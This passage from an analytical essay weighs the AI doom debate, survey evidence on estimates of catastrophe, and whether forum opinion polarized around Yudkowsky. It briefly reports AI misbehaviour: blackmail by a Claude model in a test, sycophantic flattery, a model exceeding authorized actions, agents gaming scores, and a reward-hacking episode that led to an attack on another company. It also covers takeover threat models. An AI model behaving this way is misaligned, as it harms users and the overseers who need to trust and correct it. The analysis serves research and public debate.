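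Other developers have struggled too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that alignment was not keeping pace with capabilities and that models were becoming harder to monitor, according to the newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade*. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that month and rated its misalignment risk as low.

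These two decisions are compatible, since they concern different models and a company can control a risk without removing its cause. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before the public had access. But Anthropic's rating deserves some caution, because a company whose audits missed one serious fault may have missed others.

So far, alignment seems to be falling further behind capabilities in some respects, while in others the gap looks repairable. This does not look like the sharp left turn that Soares predicted, since Anthropic judged its incidents to be more severe versions of faults it already knew about. But Cotra's account of how much changed in six months suggests that gradual change can still be fast.

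### The charge of unfalsifiability

The fourth crux determines how much the other evidence is worth. In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accused Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could count against. They did so in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a review of the pair's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three reviewers are founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in the answer. They open the essay by noting that critics think their work will destroy the world.

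They asked for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for proof from a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable to demand. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares had not foreseen how easy it would be to make language models friendly, and afterwards claimed that their theory had been compatible with friendly models all along. They compared suspicion of well-behaved AI to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, but murder is implausible without specific evidence.

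The book's online supplement does offer evidence from real systems, including blackmail by a Claude model in a test, excessive flattery by ChatGPT after an update, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares took these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answered that all the behaviours are rare and recognizably human.

The forum user S.K. replied line by line in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. S.K. pointed to GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, which has no obvious human counterpart, and noted that Grok's outburst apparently followed its developer's instruction to make politically incorrect claims if it could support them. S.K.'s stronger argument was that human drives would be little comfort, since people have committed genocide. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same point about a single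 superintelligent human with selfish preferences. Whether the behaviour is "human" or "alien" therefore doesn't settle much, because what matters is whether it would be dangerous in a far more powerful system.

Barnett and colleagues also observed that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. S.K. replied that no existing AI could survive independently or take over, so an attempt would gain it nothing. If that is right, the absence of such attempts is little evidence of what a stronger system would do. The cookie comparison is also weak because it depends on long experience with colleagues, nearly all of whom turn out to be harmless, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent systems.

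The pessimists' general defence is that their claim concerns systems not yet built. One forum user illustrated this with a dog in a burning room. A person who says the fire will kill the dog makes many checkable predictions that differ from those of someone who expects the fire to go out. But if the other person expects the fire to grow and somehow spare the dog, their predictions differ only on whether the dog dies. Others compare the situation to a game against a strong chess program, where a spectator can predict the winner without predicting any of the moves.

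Critics have good replies to both comparisons. An astronomer who says an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will be next month. A person can be sure the chess program will win because everyone knows the rules and has seen it win before. Barnett had argued on the forum that the chess comparison assumes much of what is in dispute, including that AI and humanity will be playing a game only one side can win.

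A pessimist who cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence must accept that several quiet years would have counted against the pessimistic theory. Suppose that in 2023 a pessimist gave a 60% chance that some company's models would break into real systems during a test by 2026, and an optimist gave 20%. (These percentages are invented, and neither side published any.) A break-in would triple the odds in favour of the pessimist's view, because 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the absence of one would halve them, because 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Someone who says that nothing present systems do can count against the theory therefore can't use the attack as evidence for it.

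An observation that everybody expected cannot favour one side. Some people credit MIRI with foreseeing that AI would exploit flawed scores, but researchers with no particular view on doom knew about the problem before MIRI existed. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum cited a 1998 paper about a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding toward a goal but forgot to penalize riding away, so it rode in circles.

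The charge seems right about the pessimists' confidence but wrong about their theory as a whole. Some of the theory's claims can be tested on weaker systems, such as the claims that training produces unintended traits that spread, and that tests become less useful as models learn to recognize them. Evidence since 2025 has partly confirmed both. The claim that failure becomes certain and irreversible once AI can overpower people can't be tested this way, and near-certainty of doom depends on it. A reader who defended the book said that a logical argument needs no early evidence. That is true if every premise is secure, but several of these premises are disputed claims about neural networks.

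On the optimists' side, Barnett and colleagues wrote that models had become far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI deployed them, noticed problems and fixed them. They expected AI to pass through a long middle period in which it is about as hard to control as a large company like Microsoft, and thought developers could keep correcting it throughout. This is also a forecast about systems that do not exist, so the same standard applies to it. They also argued that gradient descent gives developers fine control because it adjusts every parameter. A reader replied that the developer writes only a simple loss function and an update rule, which together would easily fit into DNA, so adjusting every parameter does not mean choosing what each one does.

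Their essay predicted that the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as sycophancy and reward hacking. Eight months later, a large reward-hacking episode led to an attack on another company. They had the type of risk right, but the scale of the episode suggests that a familiar fault can become much more dangerous.

### Results that would move each side

The strongest evidence against the optimists would be a model that kept a goal beyond its current task. METR found agents pursuing a test score, and Anthropic found models pursuing an exercise. If a model protected some other aim across unrelated jobs, or tried to pass that aim on to its successor, and nobody had trained it to do so, that would seriously weaken the claim that training dismantles secret plans. If the optimists are right, Anthropic's 30% should also keep falling as models improve, and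 the repairs made by the automated researchers should survive long further training. If known faults kept returning in stronger models, it would be hard to maintain that each generation can look after the next.

The natural time to test the pessimists' view is when AI systems can do what the pessimists fear. In August 2026, Cotra expected that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, unauthorized operation inside an AI company. If several generations of models with that ability had real opportunities to do this, did not suspect a test, and never took them, pessimists ought to become more hopeful. That ability might be one of the thresholds that Soares could not specify in 2022.

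A pessimist could still reply that a clever system would behave well until it was sure of winning. Watching its behaviour can't rule that out, so the evidence would have to come from inside the model. Researchers could train some models to hold secret goals and others not to, then ask a separate team to tell them apart without watching them act. If a method kept succeeding at this on more and more capable models, both sides could use it to check ordinary models, and the results could count against either side.

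## Whether estimates of doom rose, and among whom

If the two posts made people on LessWrong more pessimistic, those people's estimates of the risk should have risen after April 2022. Nobody seems to have asked the same people the same question before and after. The existing surveys reached different groups and asked different questions, so they cannot measure a rise, though they can provide evidence against some accounts of one.

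### Specialists in 2021

The best figures from before the posts come from Bensinger's May 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, published as *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). He contacted about 117 people, most of them at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy. Forty-four replied.

Bensinger asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for this happening because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The means were higher, at about 30% and 40%, because a minority gave very high answers. The answers he quoted ranged from about 2% to 98%. He later disclosed the five MIRI answers in a comment on "Death with Dignity", and all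 were far above these medians.

Bensinger had expected more pessimism. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would put the chance of disaster from unsolved technical problems above 10%. On the closest comparison he could make, 11 of 19 respondents (58%) did. He thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but that his original claim might also have been wrong. He also warned that people with strong views may have been more or less likely to reply.

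Most other estimates from the time were lower. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a reader who kept a database of estimates said that Bensinger's averages were about the fourth highest of some fifteen. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed a similar group at about the same time and found a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Their question covered any cause, so it should have produced higher answers than Bensinger's. If two surveys of much the same field can differ by a factor of two or three in one spring, a later survey would have to find a very large difference to show that estimates had risen.

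### Readers and forum members from 2022

In October 2022, 42 people answered a survey of the "AI risk community". Most came from Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten*, which shares many readers with LessWrong. On average, respondents gave a 42% chance of catastrophe if someone invents advanced AI. The eleven who called themselves experts or marginal experts gave an average of 52%.

The 42% figure is a mean, and Bensinger's mean on the second question was already about 40%. Comparing it with his medians instead makes it look like a sharp rise. The choice of average matters a great deal when answers are this scattered. If five people say 2%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 95%, their mean is 39%, their median is 30%, and their geometric mean (the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together) is 20%.

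The same respondents also estimated each step in a chain of events leading to catastrophe, and combining those steps gave only 22%. To explain the difference, the organizer suggested that people often judge a whole process differently from its parts, that the arithmetic mean gives a lot of weight to high answers, and that some respondents may have had in mind routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out.

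The LessWrong censuses of 2022 and 2023 had no separate question about doom from AI. In the closest question, titled "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)", respondents estimated the probability that humanity reaches 2100 *without* a catastrophe that wipes out more than 90% of people, so higher answers are more optimistic. *2022 Survey Results* reports a median of 70% and a mean of 59.2% from 161 people. A year later, the 493 responses had a median of 65% and a mean of 57.6%.

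The mean chance of avoiding catastrophe thus fell by 1.6 points. Using the spread of answers in each year, the standard error of that difference is

√(31.7²/161 + 32.9²/493) ≈ 2.9 points

so chance alone would often produce a change of this size. Some respondents may also have answered the title instead of the question, as commenters warned. If one in ten did so in 2023, the mean answer to the actual question would have been about 59.5%, which is still close to the reported figure.

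These results are evidence against a large wave of new pessimism in 2023, the year of GPT-4 and Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. They are little help in judging 2022, because both censuses came after his posts that year. The question covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, so the median 2023 estimate, a 35% chance of catastrophe, is not a p(doom) in the sense used elsewhere in the dispute.

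### Machine-learning researchers

Surveys of AI researchers allow a comparison with the wider field. Katja Grace has led a large one four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. One question asks how likely it is that the long-run effects of human-level AI will be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The median answer was 5% in 2016 and again in 2022, when the survey ran from June to August, after both of Yudkowsky's posts. It was still 5% in 2023, when the sample was much larger (Grace 2024, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*).

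Researchers did become more supportive of safety work. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that 69% thought society should give it more or much more priority, up from 49% in 2016. Apparently, either many of them took the problem more seriously without thinking disaster more likely, or the highest and lowest estimates changed while those in the middle did not.

About 15% of those contacted for the 2023 round replied. One critic suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk would be less likely to open the survey, which would make the published figures too high. If the same kinds of people stayed away each time, this bias would affect the level of the estimates more than the trend.

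| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | Extremely bad long-run effects of human-level AI | Median 5% |
| Bensinger | May 2021 | 44 of about 117 people working on AI risk | Future drastically worse because of (a) too little safety research, (b) AI not doing what its deployers intended | Medians (a) 20%, (b) 30% |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett | 2021 | A similar group | Existential catastrophe due to AI | Median 10%, mean 23% |
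| AI Impacts | Mid-2022 | Machine-learning researchers | As in 2016 | Median 5% |
| AI risk community | October 2022 | 42 people, mostly blog readers | Catastrophe, if AI is invented | Mean 42% |
| LessWrong census | 2022 | 161 who answered the question | Reaching 2100 *without* a catastrophe of any kind that kills over 90% of people | Median 70%, mean 59.2% |
| LessWrong census | 2023 | 493 who answered the question | As in 2022 | Median 65%, mean 57.6% |
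| Grace | 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | As in 2016 | Median 5% |

### Why nobody can compare before and after

A direct test would be to ask the same people the same question in, say, 2021 and 2023. Bensinger told a reader that his survey was a one-off, and he removed respondents' names before publishing the data, so outsiders could not repeat it with the same group.

The census comes closer to measuring change over time, because it repeats many questions. But it had 3,083 respondents in 2016, only 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022, and the people who stayed may have differed from those who left. About a quarter of the 2022 respondents said they had taken an earlier census, compared with 31% in 2023 and 52% in 2024, when only 279 people took part. The organizer also replaces questions to keep the form short. In the comments on *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), he wrote that he had cut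 questions about language models that he had asked a year earlier.

A few people published estimates both before and after April 2022. In April 2021, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022, a month after "Death with Dignity" and a few weeks before "AGI Ruin", he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The increase is consistent with a darkening mood, but it is only one person's revision, and rapid changes in AI at the time may also explain it.

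Christiano's estimates changed little despite ten months of argument and the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In June 2022 he put the chance of humanity losing control of its future to AI at about 20%, and in April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He was only one participant, though a well-informed one, and both estimates came after Yudkowsky's April 2022 post, so they don't show whether that post changed his view.

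### One person, several numbers

Christiano gave the 22% in "My views on 'doom'", a short post he wrote because people kept asking him for his probability of a really bad outcome from AI. He answered several versions of the question at once:

| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% | 15% for AI that humans build, 7% for later AI that those systems build |
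| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover, 9% from other causes, such as more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from further deaths, 15% from other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. He did not think a takeover would necessarily kill most people, so he put the probability of most people dying from one at only 11%.

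Christiano could truthfully have given a p(doom) of 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% on the same day, depending on which outcome he counted as doom. A journalist who quoted the lowest figure in 2022 and the highest in 2023 would have reported a fourfold rise in his pessimism even though his opinions had not changed. Christiano also wrote that his numbers vary from day to day, usually without new evidence, and that he might say 50% one day and 33% on another.

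Bensinger's respondents had the same difficulty. One gave 50% for the second question but said the answer was more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. The broad reading included futures in which nobody ever builds advanced AI and humanity misses its benefits, which most people would not call doom. Another respondent pointed out that a future far better than the present could still be drastically worse than the best one possible.

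Wording may affect machine-learning researchers' estimates too. In the 2022 round of Grace's survey, the median estimate was 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 10% that this would happen because humans could not control the AI. The second estimate should be no higher than the first, because losing control of the AI is only one way of reaching that outcome. Different random subsets of respondents answered the two questions, so the gap could be noise. Either way, a difference between 5% and 10% in surveys like this is too small to support much of a conclusion.

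### Faster AI as a rival explanation

AI improved noticeably around the time of Yudkowsky's April post. Google announced PaLM, a language model that could explain jokes, on 4 April 2022, and OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 two days later. In May DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. At the end of June Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH, a benchmark of secondary-school competition problems. Forecasters commissioned the year before by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had expected the best score by then to be about 13%.

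Somebody who became more worried that spring may therefore have been reacting to the machines and not to the forum. There are two ways this could happen. The first is simple arithmetic, since for anyone who thinks that doom from AI requires AGI,

P(doom this century) = P(AGI this century) × P(doom, given AGI)

A person who puts the chance of AGI this century at 60%, and the chance of doom if it comes at 30%, has a total doom estimate of 18%. If PaLM and DALL-E lead them to raise the 60% to 95%, the total rises to 28.5%, although their view of alignment has not changed. Estimates could rise this way only among people who had been unsure that AGI was coming. One of Bensinger's respondents already put the chance of humans achieving AGI at about 94% and the risk at about 2%, so complete certainty about AGI would have added roughly a tenth of a percentage point to the risk.

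Earlier AGI also leaves less time for alignment research, which raises the second factor. How much it rises depends on whether the research would have succeeded with more time, and people disagree about that.

The LessWrong census, which asks for the year of the singularity, gives good evidence that expectations about timing changed. In 2022 the median answer was 2043, after the organizer removed impossible and extremely distant dates. At least three quarters of those who answered in 2016 had given a year later than 2043. The median moved only to 2040 in 2023, so most of the shift happened between 2016 and the 2022 census. That period includes the release of GPT-3, among other developments, so the census cannot isolate any change in the spring of 2022. It also had far fewer respondents by then.

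Shorter timelines do not always bring higher estimates of doom. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of Grace's survey, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, but their median probability of extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%. Many of those researchers probably don't accept the arguments that connect early AGI with disaster, whereas LessWrong readers have mostly seen them and often find them persuasive. The same news could reasonably have affected the two groups differently.

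The progress of 2022 came too late to have caused Yudkowsky's pessimism. He had called the situation "incredibly grim" in September 2021, and Soares had been giving very low odds of success, on and off, since 2014. PaLM and DALL-E may still explain why Yudkowsky's and Soares's readers were more willing to listen. The posts and the new systems appeared within weeks of each other, and the survey data are too coarse to separate their effects. Each probably made the other more persuasive.

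### A general rise or a few high numbers

In a March 2023 essay on why he was less pessimistic than some of his friends, Alexander listed some published estimates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave the lowest, 2%, and the philosopher William MacAskill gave 3%. Alexander put the median machine-learning researcher at 5% to 10%, Christiano at 10% to 20%, and the average person working on alignment at about 30%. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave 35%. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave 50% on a somewhat different question, and Yudkowsky seemed to be above 90%. Alexander's own estimate was about 33%.

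The estimates on Alexander's list vary about as widely as those in 2021, when Bensinger's respondents ranged from 2% to 98%. The 30% for alignment workers matches the mean answer to Bensinger's first question and may well come from his survey, so it is not evidence that the average had risen since. Alexander also warned that his list gave the false impression that everyone except Yudkowsky was at 50% or below. He said he had trouble thinking of other well-known pessimists who had given a specific number.

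It is clear that in 2022 a few people stated very high estimates more prominently than before. A few such people can change a forum's reputation while barely affecting its average estimate. Suppose 44 researchers have a median estimate of 20%, and three of them move from 70% to 95%. The median stays the same and the mean rises by 1.7 points. But a visitor who read the most discussed posts and never saw a survey would conclude that the field had lost hope.

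In Bensinger's data, people who gave high probabilities tended to leave many more substantive comments than people who gave low ones, and he did not know why. If pessimists write more in general, the forum will look gloomier than its members are. His failed 2017 prediction fits this too. He worked at MIRI and talked to safety researchers all the time, yet he overestimated how many of them would give a probability above 10%, though some may have changed their minds in the meantime.

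None of this rules out a real but moderate rise among regular readers in the spring of 2022. Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled, and if a few hundred readers' estimates had done the same between the 2020 and 2022 censuses, the surveys would not have shown it. A general move toward Yudkowsky's own position is much harder to reconcile with the figures, because it would have pushed the typical answer in a census taken months later far below 70%.

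A February 2026 survey gave a similar result. The organizers of an event asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Most of them put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50% or higher. The sample and wording differ from Bensinger's, so the comparison is rough, but this concerned group gave about the same estimates as the specialists of 2021, after five years in which AI became much more capable and MIRI campaigned publicly.

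## The case that the forum polarized

The surveys could have missed a moderate shift within the forum. By the summer of 2022, some people close to it thought opinions about AI risk were spreading in an unhealthy way. They described something like *group polarization*, in which people who already lean one way talk to each other and end up leaning further that way.

### How like-minded groups move

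The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000) gives the usual definition of group polarization, which is that discussion predictably moves a group's members toward a more extreme point in the direction they already leaned. Psychologists measure the movement on a numerical scale, for example from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A group whose average goes from 2 to 3 has polarized, whether or not 3 is closer to the truth. Sunstein imagines a jury whose members, before they talk, favour punitive damages with a median of $1 million. He expects the jury to award more than the median, and quite possibly as much as the highest figure any juror had in mind.

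The term "polarization" is slightly misleading, because a group's members move together. A split appears only when two groups that lean opposite ways both do this.

In a 1969 experiment, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French students, who tended to like President de Gaulle and dislike Americans, discuss both. Their discussions strengthened these attitudes. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met separately from groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. In the working paper, the researchers also reported that the gap between the two cities widened and that opinions within each group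 became more alike.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) found in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even the opinions people gave anonymously had become more extreme and more uniform. This suggests that people had changed their minds, rather than just saying what their neighbours wanted to hear.

Psychologists usually explain the effect by two mechanisms. First, a group that leans one way has a limited pool of arguments, mostly for that side, so discussion gives each member more new reasons to move further that way than to move back. The second mechanism is social comparison. People want others to think well of them, so they adjust their views once they see where everyone stands, and someone who knows a fact that contradicts the group's view may keep quiet about it. In a 1986 review of the experiments, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both mechanisms operate and that exchanging arguments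 usually has the larger effect.

Sunstein adds that groups move further when their members start out extreme, share a strong identity, or meet regularly without much exposure to competing views. LessWrong has the identity and the regular meetings, but its members see plenty of competing views. Unlike the participants in the experiments, many members never join the discussion. In the 2023 census, about 42% of those who answered the question about commenting had never posted a comment. They can still absorb the arguments and notice which ones other readers applaud.

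### Three ways to reach 67%

A worked example shows why a shift in opinion is so hard to interpret. Suppose that the odds of disaster from AI are 1:4, or 20%, before anyone considers the arguments, and that each sound argument doubles or halves them. Three people have each found two arguments for expecting disaster and one against. Each of them calculates

1/4 × 2² × (1/2) = 1/2

which is odds of 1:2, or 33%. Then they meet. No two of them have found the same argument, so together they know six for and three against:

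1/4 × 2⁶ × (1/2)³ = 2

The odds are now 2:1, a probability of 67%. All three leave twice as worried as they arrived, and more worried than any of them had been before. This meets the standard definition of group polarization, even though all three reasoned correctly.

Now suppose that three more arguments against disaster exist, and nobody looked for them. With six on each side, everything cancels:

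1/4 × 2⁶ × (1/2)⁶ = 1/4

The right answer is 20%. Discussion has moved the group from 33% to 67%, further from the truth, although every argument was sound.

A third possibility is that the three read the same essay and picked up the same two arguments for and one against. Pooling their arguments then adds nothing new, so they should stay at 33%. If they treat what they hear from each other as new, they count six for and three against and reach 67% again.

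An outsider could not tell these cases apart from the estimates alone. They would also need to know whether people had searched equally hard for arguments on both sides, and whether those arguments were independent. Several of the 43 points in "AGI Ruin", for example, depend on the same claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, so a reader who raises the odds separately for each point counts that claim several times.

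Knowing that a search is one-sided helps. If the group realized that it finds every argument for disaster but only half of those against, it could count each opposing argument twice and return to 20%. In practice, nobody on LessWrong knows the ratio.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018) distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. An *epistemic bubble* leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. For example, someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics may hear about new operas but not about the country's slide into fascism. In an *echo chamber*, members have been taught to distrust outsiders before hearing them. Contrary evidence can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because the members already have an explanation for why outsiders would produce it.

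LessWrong does not look much like a bubble on this subject, since anyone who followed the debate there in 2022 could easily get from Yudkowsky's list to Christiano's disagreements. The second condition is a more plausible charge. Yudkowsky had written in "AGI Ruin" that the AI safety field could not recognize real progress. Whether or not he was right, a reader who believed him had a reason to discount a rebuttal from the field before reading it.

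But by Nguyen's definition, an echo chamber also requires its members to share certain core beliefs, including the reasons for distrusting outsiders. His main example is the audience of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who attacked the mainstream media, gave familiar words private meanings, and treated people who disagreed with him as untrustworthy. LessWrong has a private vocabulary too, as Pope complained, but it does not require members to hold any particular belief about doom. Some of its most active writers on AI thought Yudkowsky was badly wrong.

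Philosophers also disagree about whether these structures are bad in themselves. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues that they always are, and that people in one should try to get out. Others think it depends on what the structure keeps out. Astronomers, for example, ignore people who think the Earth is flat and seem to lose nothing by it. If the pessimists are right about AI, some of their impatience with critics is similarly harmless, so an outsider cannot judge the charge without first forming a view about AI.

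### What the theory predicts

| If the forum polarized, one would expect | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Members move further in the direction they already leaned | No large rise in surveys between 2021 and 2023, though a moderate one is possible |
| Members' estimates become more alike | Published estimates still ran from 2% to above 90% in March 2023 |
| Respected members' conclusions spread without new arguments | "Death with Dignity" caused a large reaction and contained few arguments |
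| The closest circles move furthest | Five MIRI researchers gave 66% to 98%, far above the medians for the whole survey |
| Opposing camps stop sharing a venue | The optimists set up their own website and chat server |

The spread of estimates is the best evidence that the forum as a whole did not polarize. In Colorado, discussion made opinions within each group more alike, but LessWrong's best-known writers were about as far apart after two years of argument as they had been before.

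MIRI fits the theory better than the forum does. It is small, its members talk to each other constantly, and they were worried before they joined. Yudkowsky recalled that his estimate of doom had been around 50% in the early 2010s, and by 2022 he was close to certain. On the log-odds scale he used to measure dignity, 50% and 99% are about 6.6 bits apart.

The five answers have other possible explanations. MIRI had spent several of those years on a research programme that failed, and people learn something about how hard a problem is when they try hard to solve it and fail. MIRI also presumably attracted and hired people who were already unusually worried. The answers still differed considerably, with three at 70% or below, so daily contact with Yudkowsky had not brought everyone to his view. Earlier estimates from the same five people would help to separate the explanations, but nobody has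 published any.

### Deference to Yudkowsky

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made the most direct charge in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He wrote most of the essay after "Death with Dignity" appeared and published it that June on the Effective Altruism Forum, which shares many readers with LessWrong. He thought a decent number of people had become "more freaked out than they need to be", and that excessive deference to Yudkowsky might be an important reason. He worried especially about newcomers, who may not know how widely opinions in the field vary. He put existential risk from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent, which he still called extremely high.

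In later reflections on the essay, Garfinkel pointed to the reaction to "Death with Dignity" as evidence. The post had no substantial new arguments, and he could not imagine it having nearly as large an impact if anyone else had written it. He inferred that people were responding to Yudkowsky's beliefs as well as his reasons for them.

This seems right but incomplete. Readers may also have been responding to arguments they already knew, since MIRI had been publishing them for months, and a blunt summary can make people face something they had avoided. Deference is not necessarily a mistake either, because someone who knows little about a subject should give some weight to the opinion of someone who has studied it for twenty years.

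The trouble begins when people count the same opinion repeatedly. Suppose ten readers would each put the risk at 10% by their own reasoning. Each then splits the difference with Yudkowsky, who says 99%, and ends up at about 55%. An outsider who averages all eleven published estimates gets about 59% and sees broad agreement that disaster is more likely than not. Before anyone deferred, the average was 18%. The outsider might now move toward 59% too, extending what Garfinkel calls a deference cascade.

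Nguyen illustrates the point with a teacher called Guru Jane, whose followers repeat whatever she says. Their agreement adds nothing to her testimony, however many of them there are, just as a second copy of the same newspaper adds nothing to the first. But he allows that agreement among scientists who accept climate change counts for something, even though most of them have not analysed the data themselves, because they have good reasons to trust the specialists. Whether LessWrong readers resemble the scientists or the followers depends partly on how much Yudkowsky's forecasts deserve trust.

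### The dispute over his record

Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's forecasting record was mixed at best. In an essay he last revised at about twenty, Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build a transformative AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would need little computing power, rewrite itself and quickly overtake the world. AI progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

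Garfinkel warned readers that he had "cherry-picked" these examples, and that a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained that he had used the ones that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists. Like the one-sided search in the worked example, his list included the misses and left out the hits. He also conceded that he had not done enough to support his central claim, that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to other established researchers. The examples still bear on the point he cared about, because they involve confident predictions of imminent catastrophe or transformation, like Yudkowsky's current one.

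Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but objected that anyone who develops new ideas will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have often made no bold claims. He thought the main purpose of deferring to someone is to decide which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky was among the best in the world on this measure. Garfinkel replied that original thinking and giving reliable probabilities are different skills, since the first person to take a theory seriously may have done so because the evidence was good or because he is easily convinced.

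Ngo also argued that moderate deference does little damage. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research, and everyone else in the field is at 10%. A reader halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and gives the result 30% of the total weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.21

The reader ends up at about 21%, compared with 10% if they had ignored Yudkowsky. Ngo thought that a factor of two would seldom change which research to fund, given how uncertain everything else is.

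Shah disagreed. He took Yudkowsky to be about 99.99% sure of doom. If that is right, preventing an engineered pandemic from ending humanity matters in only one world out of 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. For someone who puts the chance of doom below 50%, as Shah did, the same work loses less than half its value. A funder who adopted Yudkowsky's number would have to stop funding nearly everything except work on AI.

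The two arguments are compatible. If Ngo's percentages were estimates of doom, moving from 10% to 21% would reduce the value of pandemic work by about an eighth, which most funders could ignore. Shah's enormous factor applies only to people who become nearly certain of doom. So the harm from deference depends on how many people came close to adopting Yudkowsky's position, and the survey figures suggest that few did.

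### Who stays to argue

A forum can look polarized without anyone having changed their mind. Garfinkel mentioned in a footnote that people who spend a long time on AI risk may, as a group, overestimate it, because those who find the arguments persuasive are more likely to keep thinking about them.

The effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 people read the case for doom. A hundred of them put the risk at 30% and the other 900 put it at 2%, so the average estimate is about 5%. Half of the worried readers go on to study the subject, but only one in fifty of the others does. The resulting field has 68 members, and their average estimate is about 23%. In this invented example, the specialists' average is more than four times that of the original readers, even though nobody changed their estimate.

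Nguyen describes a similar trap, in which a person who believes in the Paleo diet chooses trusted advisers because they believe in it too, and so should not be reassured by their agreement. Some of this selection happens on the forum. In the 2023 census, 28.5% of those who said how they had found LessWrong came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction by Yudkowsky. About 38% had read all or nearly all of his Sequences. Such people probably began with more trust in his judgement than a random group of engineers would have.

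The pessimists can answer that if the people who study AI risk longest are the most worried, part of the reason may be that they understand it best. Selection may also work in the other direction, since someone who becomes certain of doom has less reason to keep working on the problem. And judging by the census question on global catastrophe, the readers who arrived through Yudkowsky's fiction were, as a group, far less pessimistic than he was, so they had not simply adopted his estimate.

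### Despair in the comments

Some people took the April post, "Death with Dignity", very hard. One reader asked in the comments what anyone could do to help besides alignment research. Another suggested guidance on mental health and wrote that the post had brought them to tears. This reader guessed, without data, that the idea of doom hurt between 10% and 40% of AI researchers quite badly.

A climate activist replied with practical advice. Activists had also faced a disaster they did not expect to stop, and despair had become one of the main threats to their work. The activist's group had started to treat mental health as a resource to plan for, asking members which kinds of work they could keep up for a decade. Its members had found that people did not need optimism to keep acting.

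Other commenters considered desperate measures. One wrote that "a cornered rat should always fight" and proposed that two researchers take drugs while one controlled an electrode in the other's brain to reward work. Another could imagine a third world war being a great thing because each side would bomb the other's chip factories. Sunstein's theory predicts this sort of drift, in which people who share a premise come to find increasingly strange proposals reasonable.

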